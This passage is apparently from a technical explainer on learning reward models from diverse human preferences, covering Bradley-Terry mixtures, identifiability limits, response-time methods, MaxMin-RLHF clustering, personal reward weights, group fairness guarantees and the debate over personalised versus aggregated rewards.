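*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives another reason to allow abstention. In its simulations, which are also stylised, letting people report indecision avoided the distortions that forced choices cause and made learning much faster.

Repeats can even reveal how strongly people feel, if their mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known confidence parameter β. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, use this to rank options by average utility. If a person picks a in W of d repeats, one of their methods estimates a's lead in utility as

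(H(W) − H(d − W)) / β, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

The error in the average estimate shrinks exponentially as the number of repeats, d, grows. For utilities between 0 and 1, the number of repeats needed grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. Provably, no method can improve on this rate.

When the stakes are larger, people make fewer mistakes, so each person has to judge the pair more times. In the college example, with β = 1, the grant information gets about 42% of single votes despite its higher average utility. The estimate above puts it ahead on average only when each person has judged the pair at least 31 times. Aiyer and Shao point out that an early dataset from LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had fewer than three votes per user.

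Repeating one question also doesn't link a person's answers to different questions. The two populations described earlier have identical vote shares, but one is split between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, and the other between B, A, C and C, A, B. If nobody makes mistakes, repeats would indicate two groups with consistent, opposing answers on every pair in both populations, but not how the groups on one pair overlap with those on another.

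### Two groups with Bradley-Terry noise

Stronger assumptions can make anonymous comparisons enough. Suppose there are exactly two groups, and each makes mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model with its own reward function. If the first group makes up a share w of the population, the vote share of a against b is

w × σ(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) + (1 − w) × σ(r₂(a) − r₂(b))

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that with at least five options, the exact vote shares on all pairs almost always determine w and both reward functions, except for which group is called the first. "Almost always" means that the parameter values where this fails have zero volume, a property called generic identifiability.

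Counting equations and unknowns makes it plausible that five options are enough. Each reward function has n − 1 unknowns after we fix its zero point, so with w there are 2n − 1 in total. Four options give 7 unknowns but only 6 vote shares, while five give 9 unknowns and 10 vote shares. The equations are nonlinear, however, so they could still have several solutions. The proof therefore rewrites them as polynomials and uses computer algebra to solve one specific case, which has exactly two solutions that differ only in the order of the groups. A result from algebraic geometry extends this to nearly all cases with five options. Each further option adds equations that are easy to solve for its two rewards, one for each group.

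The exceptions include the populations we might care about most, such as two equal groups with exactly opposite rewards. Populations close to this are recoverable in theory but require a lot of data. For example, two populations might each consist of a 51% group and a 49% group with opposite rewards. In the first population, the larger group gives options 1 and 2 a reward of 1 and all others 0. In the second, it gives option 2 a reward of −1 instead. No vote share differs between these populations by more than one percentage point, so telling them apart would take roughly ten thousand comparisons of a single pair.

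The theorem covers only two groups and gives no guarantee about how much data or computation is needed. In their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

### When the noise has a different shape

The assumed noise makes this recovery possible. Within a single Bradley-Terry group, the vote shares for A against B and B against C determine the share for A against C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C about 88% of the time. A departure from this pattern is evidence of a second group, but only if each group's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model.

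Suppose everyone ranks the options identically and misclicks on one comparison in ten, however far apart the options are. Every pair then splits 90% to 10%. A single Bradley-Terry reward can't fit this, because if A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, A must beat C almost 99% of the time. A two-group mixture can fit it as closely as we like, with 90% of people holding the true ranking, 10% holding its reverse, and large reward gaps between options in both groups. A developer who fit this mixture would wrongly conclude that a tenth of the population wants the opposite of everyone else.

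Adding more options doesn't necessarily reveal the error. With ten options, there are 45 pairwise vote shares and the model has only 19 unknowns, which leaves 26 vote shares to check the model against. In this example, the false mixture passes all 26 checks.

If the noise can take any form, even the direction of a preference is uncertain. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives each pair its own level of attention, which scales the effect of rewards, and its own default, which is a pull towards one answer regardless of reward. The paper proves that every reward function can then explain any vote shares strictly between 0 and 100%. For example, a 90% vote for answer *a* fits either a reward lead of 2.2 for *a* with no default, or a lead of 1 for *b* with a default pull of 3.2 towards *a*. A larger model or more data of the same kind wouldn't resolve this.

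### When opposite opinions cancel

Restricting the reward functions also helps, but the benefit is limited. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that a developer can find two answers that differ in any chosen combination of those features.

With two features, each person's weights can be drawn as a point on a circle. A comparison cuts the circle in half, and the vote share is the fraction of people on one side. Turning the cut slightly adds people to that side at one end of the cut and removes people from it at the opposite end. Anonymous comparisons therefore reveal how many more people hold a view than hold its exact opposite, but not how many hold each.

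Ge and colleagues prove that this is enough to find the average weights, because exact opposites also cancel in the average. This is consistent with the theorem that comparisons can't always determine average utility, because Ge and colleagues give everyone's weights the same total length, which rules out a minority that cares ten times as much.

Anonymous comparisons don't reveal how the weights vary across users. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want long answers and half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In a second population, half want formal answers, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations, even with Bradley-Terry noise, so the developer can't tell whether to offer a choice of length or of formality.

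Two linked comparisons per person are enough to reveal the whole distribution of preferences. On the circle, the people who say yes to one question and no to a slightly rotated version of it all lie within one thin wedge, and we can count everyone by moving the wedge around the circle. One comparison per person is also enough if people can record whether their preference is strong.

### Choosing among three options

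Developers can avoid linking each person's responses by asking each person to pick the best of three options. Suppose half of people value a controversial answer 3 units above a plain one, and the other half value it 3 units below. Against one plain answer, it gets 50% of the votes, the same as if everyone valued the two equally. When a second, identical plain answer is added, and the chance of picking each option is proportional to exp(reward), which extends the Bradley-Terry model to three options, the controversial answer gets 47% of the votes. It would get 33% if everyone valued all three equally.

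The algebra shows where the extra information comes from. Let w now be the weight a person puts on some feature, and let one answer have slightly more of it than its otherwise identical alternatives, by an amount x. Up to terms in x², its share of the votes is

- against one alternative: 1/2 + (average of w) × x/4
- against two alternatives: 1/3 + (average of w) × 2x/9 + (average of w²) × x²/27

The average of w² measures the spread and appears only when there are two alternatives. With one, every even power of x drops out.

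Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, bring this idea to chatbot training. They restate a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, under which one choice per person is enough to recover the full distribution of weights, given unlimited people. The theorem assumes rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and the noise just described. It also has four conditions:

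- Each person chooses among at least three options.
- The features vary freely in every direction around zero, so the options can differ in any combination of qualities.
- People's weights are unrelated to the options they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough, as they are for normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

The third condition could easily fail for a chatbot, because users write their own prompts and what they ask about may be related to what they want.

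Without the restriction on rewards, three-way choices solve the problem only for small sets of options. With just A, B and C, and if people make no mistakes, the share who rank them A, B, C is the share who prefer B to C minus the share who pick B as the best of three. Similar formulas give the other five rankings. With four options, anonymous choices no longer determine the share of people with each ranking. For example, a population split evenly between the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C makes the same anonymous choices from every set of options as one split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. We therefore can't learn whether the people who prefer A to B are the same people who prefer C to D.

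*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly concludes that when utilities are normally distributed, pairwise comparisons can't reveal how the utilities of different options are correlated. It therefore recommends asking people to choose the best of three options.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users who each made one choice between phrases describing personality traits. Of these users, 30% had one personality, 30% had its exact opposite, and 40% had a third. The table shows how accurately the best policy for each personality predicted the choices of users who had it.

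| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Learned groups, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Learned groups, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Offering three options improved accuracy with the two opposed personalities, but it stayed far below the level reached when the groups were known. Evidently, groups that can be recovered in theory can still be hard to recover in practice. Some of the gain may also come from each answer carrying more information, since picking the best of three settles two comparisons.

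### Response times

Another source of information is how long people take to answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of decisions. A person's evidence moves up and down at random but drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in utility between the two. The person decides when the evidence reaches a threshold at b or −b. Without the response times, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model again, with confidence parameter 2b.

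People decide faster when they have more at stake. With a threshold of 1, the average decision takes 0.33 units of time when the utility difference is 3, and 0.76 when it is 1. Decision times can therefore distinguish the two populations from earlier, which error-free choices can't. People who pick an option decide faster on average than those who reject it if half the population gains 3 from it and the rest lose 1, but slower if half gains 1 and the rest lose 3.

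Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that turns each response time into a weight. If each choice is counted as +1 or −1 and multiplied by its weight, the average of the results is an unbiased estimate of the average utility difference, whatever the mixture of people. They also show how to estimate the threshold from the fastest responses. Each person needs to answer only once and can stay anonymous.

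The main assumption is that everyone has the same threshold. If low-income students read about the Pell Grant more carefully than other users, they would take longer, and the method could wrongly interpret their slower responses as indifference. The basic version also treats the whole response time as deliberation, so developers would have to correct for the time spent reading long answers.

In simulations, the error of a fit to choices alone stopped shrinking as data accumulated, while the error of a fit that included response times kept falling. In the test on real people, 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Echenique and colleagues fitted two weights, one for money and one for delay, and compared their direction with the average of separate fits to each participant. With 5,000 choices, the estimate was about 4 degrees off when it used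 response times, while the estimate without them levelled off at about 6.5 degrees. The improvement is consistent but small, and standard chatbot datasets don't record response times. The method also recovers only the average, so it would improve a single reward function without finding the groups.

### What each method has to assume

Anonymous comparisons provide only vote shares, so if methods that learn from the same pool lead to different conclusions about groups, the difference must come from their assumptions.

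| Method | What it must assume to recover real differences between people |
|---|---|
| Pareto Optimal Preference Learning | Mistakes are rare, each group has judged the pairs on which others contradict it, and the reward functions are too simple to combine different groups' views |
| Distributional preference learning | The two answers' scores are independent or have a known correlation, and the chosen form of distribution fits |
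| Mixture of Bradley-Terry rewards, as in *MiCRo* | Mistakes within each group follow the model, the number of groups is right, and the comparisons cover enough pairs |
| Pairwise calibrated ensemble | People's real rankings are the only ones the fitting procedure could use to match the vote shares |
| Shared directions, as in Decomposed Reward Models | Rewards are weighted sums of the features, and people disagree along the directions in which answers vary most |

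When people split evenly between two options, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning with a strict filter keeps a reward function for each side, even if everyone answered at random. A perfectly calibrated ensemble also needs half its weight on each side. A Bradley-Terry mixture can fit the same split with either one indifferent group or two opposed ones, and only comparisons with other options could favour one explanation over the other. Treating the ensemble's members as groups of people requires an assumption about noise, which matching the vote shares does not.

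Developers can check these assumptions without identifying everyone in the pool. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated answers from a small subset of people and leaving the rest anonymous. The same approach works with two different questions per person. In the earlier example of two populations with identical vote shares, half the people in one prefer both A to B and B to C, while nobody in the other does. A learned set of weighted reward functions predicts what share of people give both answers, so linked answers from a hundred people would be enough to detect a set that describes the wrong population.

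## Learning group rewards from several answers by the same person

Developers can use linked answers to learn reward functions as well as to check a learned set. If each person in the pool has made several comparisons, developers can group people by the pattern of their answers and learn a reward function for each group, without recording anyone's name. The links show which opinions the same people tend to hold, information that vote shares don't contain.

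### Expectation-maximisation

If developers knew the groups, they could fit a reward function to each one. If they knew the reward functions, they could tell which group each person belonged to. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method, starts with a guess and improves the groups and the rewards in turn. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use the following version:

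1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each person, multiply together the Bradley-Terry probabilities that a model gives to all of that person's recorded choices. Do this for every model.
3. Assign the person to the group whose model gives the highest product.
4. Refit each group's model to the comparisons of the people now in the group.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.

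Suppose, as before, that half of a population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Everyone judges all three pairs without mistakes. The two models start with rankings that nobody holds, and each gives its options rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the probability each model assigns to a person's three choices.

| Person's ranking | Model 1 (A, C, B) | Model 2 (B, C, A) |
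|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| C, B, A | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Both models are wrong, but each fits a different half of the population better than the other model does. Step 3 therefore separates the two halves correctly, and the first refit gives each group its true ranking.

Without the links between one person's answers, the algorithm would have to assign each comparison to a model separately. A over B, A over C and C over B would go to model 1, and their opposites to model 2. Each model would then be refitted to the comparisons it already fits, so the wrong rankings would never change.

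People make mistakes, so one or two answers may not be enough to identify someone's group. Suppose two groups disagree about every pair, and each person picks their own group's favourite 70% of the time. If the models correctly predict each group's favourites and are equally confident about every pair, they assign 30% of people to the wrong group after one answer, 16% after five and 5% after fifteen. Answers about pairs on which the groups agree don't help identify a person's group.

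EM can also get stuck at a poor solution. For example, if the models start out identical, each person's answers fit all of them equally well, so EM can't separate the groups. Statisticians usually run EM from several starting points and keep the best fit.

### A lower bound on the harm from averaging

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with what they call an impossibility result. They argue that a single reward fitted to the pool aims for the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. (It can reach that average only if one reward function can reproduce all the vote shares.) The fitted parameters then differ from a group's own parameters by at least

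ε × (1 − s) / (4D)

Here s is the group's share, D is a limit on the size of the answers' feature vectors, and ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. If the groups supply 80% and 20% of the feedback, the bound is four times as large for the smaller group.

A second bound states that the trained policy gives a group less reward than a policy trained for that group alone, by at least a constant times ε(1 − s)/τ². The proof sketch uses the squared difference in rewards, so ε(1 − s) should probably be squared too. The bound is still largest for small, distinctive groups.

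The theorem supports MaxMin-RLHF less than it first appears to. When groups want different things, any single policy must fall short of some group's ideal, and MaxMin-RLHF also trains a single policy. The theorem is a better argument for serving groups separately than for replacing one compromise policy with another.

Chakraborty and colleagues showed how quickly a smaller group can lose out. They had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different preferences, varied the ratio of the groups in the training data, and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

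| Ratio of groups | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at 2:1, the model did no better than chance for the smaller group. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss this, because accuracy weighted by group size is about 69% at both 1:1 and 10:1.

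### Finding groups in practice

To test EM, Chakraborty and colleagues mixed 60 simulated users, 30 from each of two groups. They gave the algorithm the number of groups but not each user's membership. By the fourth iteration, it had placed every user correctly in all three datasets. The groups were the same size, so the test doesn't show whether EM would find a group that made up a tenth of the pool.

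Clustering worked less well in a simulation by Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They created 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed and one technical, and raters followed their group's preference 80–85% of the time. Each rater judged 15 to 18 prompts, giving 971 comparisons in total. The method grouped raters once, by the average content and length of the answers they preferred, and then fitted a reward model to each cluster, whereas EM alternates between these steps.

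Accuracy rose considerably even though the clusters matched the true groups only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

| Group | One reward for everyone | One reward per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Best served by the single reward | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Third | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the original gap to a majority that dominates the averaged reward, but they had made the groups equal in size. Their single-reward baseline was less accurate than guessing, which may explain some of the 21-point overall gain. With only about 80 test comparisons per group, each group's accuracy has a standard error of about five points.

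### Shared components with personal weights

People don't always fall into a few distinct groups. Someone might want detailed answers most of the time and short ones occasionally. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, therefore give each person a personal mixture of shared reward functions:

person's reward for an answer = [the sum of weight k × component k's reward over all B components]

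The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Hidden groups are the special case in which each person puts all their weight on one component. Suppose a long answer scores 2 points higher than a short one under the first component and 2 points lower under the second. For someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the long answer scores 1 point higher overall, so they choose it 73% of the time.

Training fits the components and everyone's weights together to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. Each person counts equally, however many comparisons they supplied. The method resembles Decomposed Reward Models, but it learns the components from choices grouped by person rather than from how answers differ.

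For a new person, the components stay fixed and only the weights need fitting, which takes few comparisons because there are few unknowns. In the experiments, each component was a weighted sum of 4,096 features from an existing reward model, so a separate reward function for each person would have had 4,096 unknowns. Fitting a new person's weights on five components involves only four unknowns, since the weights must add up to 1.

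Bose and colleagues tested the method on people who had contributed no training data. The table compares its accuracy with that of a single reward fitted to the pooled data.

| Dataset | Comparisons from each new person | Pooled reward | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training user | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
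| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training user | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM is the easiest test because its users are simulated and their true rewards are weighted sums of ten reward models, which is exactly the form the method assumes. The gain on PRISM is more impressive because it comes from the real preferences of 643 new people. But four comparisons per person give little information about individual preferences, so part of that gain may come from better shared components rather than from the personal weights. On Reddit TL;DR, most of the advantage disappeared when the pooled reward had more data.

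*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) reports that related work found ten comparisons are enough to fit a new person's weights. It also allows negative weights. Without them, the model can represent someone who dislikes a quality that others value only if one of the components happens to penalise it.

### Inferring a reward without refitting

Another approach skips the fitting step for new people. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer that takes a person's past comparisons as input and predicts their next choice. The simplified version they analyse works like a weighted vote. Each past choice counts towards one of the new options, and counts more if the past pair differed in similar ways to the new pair. The model learns which similarities matter during training.

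They prove that this version stays biased for some people even with unlimited examples, because choices understate strong preferences. If each choice is scored as +1 or −1, the average score under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.46 when an option's reward is higher by 1, and 0.91 when it is higher by 3. The average only roughly doubles when the difference in reward triples, and a simple weighted vote can't correct for this across all people.

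They solve this by also recording response times. In the drift-diffusion model described earlier, dividing the average score by the average response time gives exactly twice the lead, or 2 and 6 in this example.

An ordinary fit to enough varied comparisons recovers the weights of a person's reward if their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Sun, Xu and Wei describe adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only the one-layer model.

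They also tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, where each pair was a coin toss between its two foods. The table shows how well the model predicted the choices of people who weren't in the training data.

| Examples from the new people | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
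| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped more as the number of examples grew. However, the theory averages these times over several people who share a reward function and answer the same questions, so the developer must already know which people share one.

### Raising the worst-off group

Developers who have one reward function per group can give each user a policy trained on their own group's function. Sometimes they want a single policy for everyone instead. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that maximises

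[the lowest average reward of any group] − τ × [the penalty for drifting from the original policy]

In each round of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which measures a society's welfare by that of its worst-off member.

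The following example, which ignores the drift penalty, shows what this can cost a majority.

| Policy | Reward to 90% of people | Reward to 10% of people | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

Maximising the average gives policy 1. Under the worst-off rule, which excludes policy 1, each person in the majority loses at least 4 units so that each person in the minority can gain 3. Policies 1 and 2 are both Pareto-optimal across groups. But the rule doesn't distinguish policy 2 from policy 3, even though 2 dominates 3, unless the developer breaks ties in favour of the next worst-off group.

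If only one policy achieves the highest minimum, it must be Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have at least as high a minimum. The drift penalty rules out ties between different policies. MaxMin-RLHF's ideal policy is therefore Pareto-optimal across groups if we subtract the penalty from each group's reward.

*MPO* (2025) derives the worst-off rule from a weighted sum of the groups' rewards by choosing the weights that minimize the total. The ideal max-min policy is therefore also the best policy for one particular weighted average of those rewards. A single reward function could produce it, but finding the right weights requires knowing each group's reward function. Ordinary pooling instead weights each group by how much data it contributed.

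Chakraborty and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Tulu2-7B, an open language model. GPT-4 judged, from each group's point of view, how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. These are averages over the three datasets:

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off rule | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

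The rule helped the second group without hurting the first, possibly because many answers could please both. In an earlier test with GPT-2, 80% of the feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones, and a review can clearly be both. The large advantage over the 10:1 baseline is somewhat misleading, because the EM test used equal groups, which makes the 1:1 baseline the closest match. The lead over that baseline was about four points, which could be chance with only 50 prompts per dataset.

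A deeper problem is that the worst-off group can't be identified without knowing the zero point of each group's reward, which comparisons don't determine. The rule may also take too much from other groups to help one that is hard to satisfy. If no policy can give one group more than 3 units of reward, the rule might take 5 units from another group to raise the first from 2.9 to 3.

Voting avoids comparing rewards between people. In Freedman's system, a jury of personal reward models ranks several candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. The reason is that adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result, which matters because language models often produce several similar answers. But if most of the jury shares a favourite, that answer always wins, however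 low the minority ranks it.

### Comparing each group with its own best result

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give each group its own standard. They consider one prompt with a fixed list of candidate answers. A lottery gives each answer a probability, and it is feasible if it stays close enough to the original policy. For each group they define

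distortion = [average utility under the group's best feasible lottery] / [average utility under the learned policy]

A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would under the best lottery for its members. A group that is hard to please can have a distortion of 1 even if its utility is low.

The method requires a record of each person's groups in both training and use, but only one comparison per person. A person can belong to several groups, such as older people and coffee experts. The algorithm keeps one lottery over answers for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. After each comparison, it shifts the lotteries of that person's groups towards answers that do well against the current policy.

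Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data and Bradley-Terry choices, every group's distortion is at most about

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

for utilities between 0 and 1. This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 4. The guarantee weakens as people become more consistent, because their choices reveal less about how much they care. No algorithm can guarantee a better factor if membership says nothing about preferences. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

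With six groups and four answers, the 95% guarantee requires roughly 190,000 people per group to bring the error in the margin of victory below 10 percentage points. The method did well with far less data in an experiment based on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served of the six groups.

| Method | Worst distortion |
|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 |
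| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 |
| Every coffee equally likely | 1.12 |

Nash learning looks for a lottery that no other lottery beats in a vote. The groupwise method had lower distortion than both alternatives in every group, including the population as a whole. Choosing coffees at random did almost as well, partly because the feasible lotteries had to stay near random choice. In a second test, with simulated ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", random choice did much worse, with a distortion of 1.74 compared with 1.07 for the groupwise method.

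These results don't make the majority worse off, because different people can receive different answers. If groups don't overlap and each gets its own best lottery, the outcome is Pareto-optimal among policies that treat all members of a group alike. The general guarantee is weaker because a policy can come within 8% of every group's best result and still be dominated by another policy.

A compromise is to maximise average welfare while guaranteeing certain groups a minimum level, as Latham and Moharrami (2026) do in work cited by Brodkey and colleagues. The size of the minimum determines how much the majority gives up, but developers have to express it in units of utility, which people's choices alone may not reveal.

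### What these methods assume

The table summarises what developers need to record and decide in advance.

| Method | Data required | Choice required |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Several comparisons per person | Number of groups |
| Personal weights | Several comparisons per person, including new users | Number of components |
| In-context adaptation | Examples from the new person, and response times from people known to share a reward | Features that describe the answers |
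| Groupwise guarantees | Group membership and one comparison per person | List of groups |

The number of groups is hard to choose because adding groups never makes the rewards fit the training data worse, even when each person becomes a group of one. Chakraborty and colleagues set the number to two because they had created two groups. Gopinadh and colleagues tried two to six groups and chose the number that gave the most clearly separated clusters. This gave the correct answer, three, but the clusters were only weakly separated.

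The methods that link answers also assume that a person's preferences stay the same across comparisons. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same annotator may judge the same pair differently at different times. Occasional slips average out over many answers, but lasting changes don't. Someone who wants short responses at work and long ones at home would appear to have weak preferences. The PrefMoE model mixes several reward functions according to the behaviour being judged rather than the person judging it. That could capture some differences between situations, but it can't serve two people who disagree about the same behaviour.

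Freedman deals with slower changes by periodically asking new people a small set of the original questions, fitting their weights and adding them to the jury. The shared components stay fixed, so updates take little work. But if people come to care about something that none of the components measures, no set of weights can represent it.

### Personalised or aggregated rewards

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, because people with unusual preferences get better answers and nobody else gets worse ones. This is plausible for matters like tone and length, but it assumes that the answers one person gets don't affect anyone else.

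The echo-chamber objection challenges that assumption. A model that learns someone's political views may keep confirming them, and if everyone has such a model, people lose the common ground they need for public debate. Gârbacea replies that shared models also narrow opinion, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models came with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The study shows a drawback of shared models, but not that personalised ones would avoid echo chambers. The more practical reply is to require some diversity of viewpoints in the answers, which many users may want anyway.

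Gârbacea notes that a system may be able to infer someone's health, politics or sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences. The proposed privacy protections are to collect less data, to let people inspect and delete what the system has learned, and to train on users' own devices where possible. Personal weights are well suited to on-device training because a phone could fit a handful of them itself, given the components' scores for the answers its owner compared. But weights that predict a person's choices well will also reveal something about that person to anyone who obtains them.

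Critics also worry that a detailed model of someone's preferences would make them easier to manipulate. Gârbacea responds that pushing everyone towards majority norms is manipulation too. This seems the weakest reply, because a bland shared style doesn't exploit what a particular person finds persuasive.

Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which models would adapt freely to individual preferences about style, length and technical level. On value-laden topics, they would adapt only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy and protection from harm would be the same for everyone. These limits would also preserve shared standards that regulators can check. But people disagree about what counts as harmful, and developers can't resolve that disagreement by giving each group its own reward function. They still have to choose a way to combine the groups'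 preferences, such as averaging them, prioritizing the worst-off group or taking a vote.
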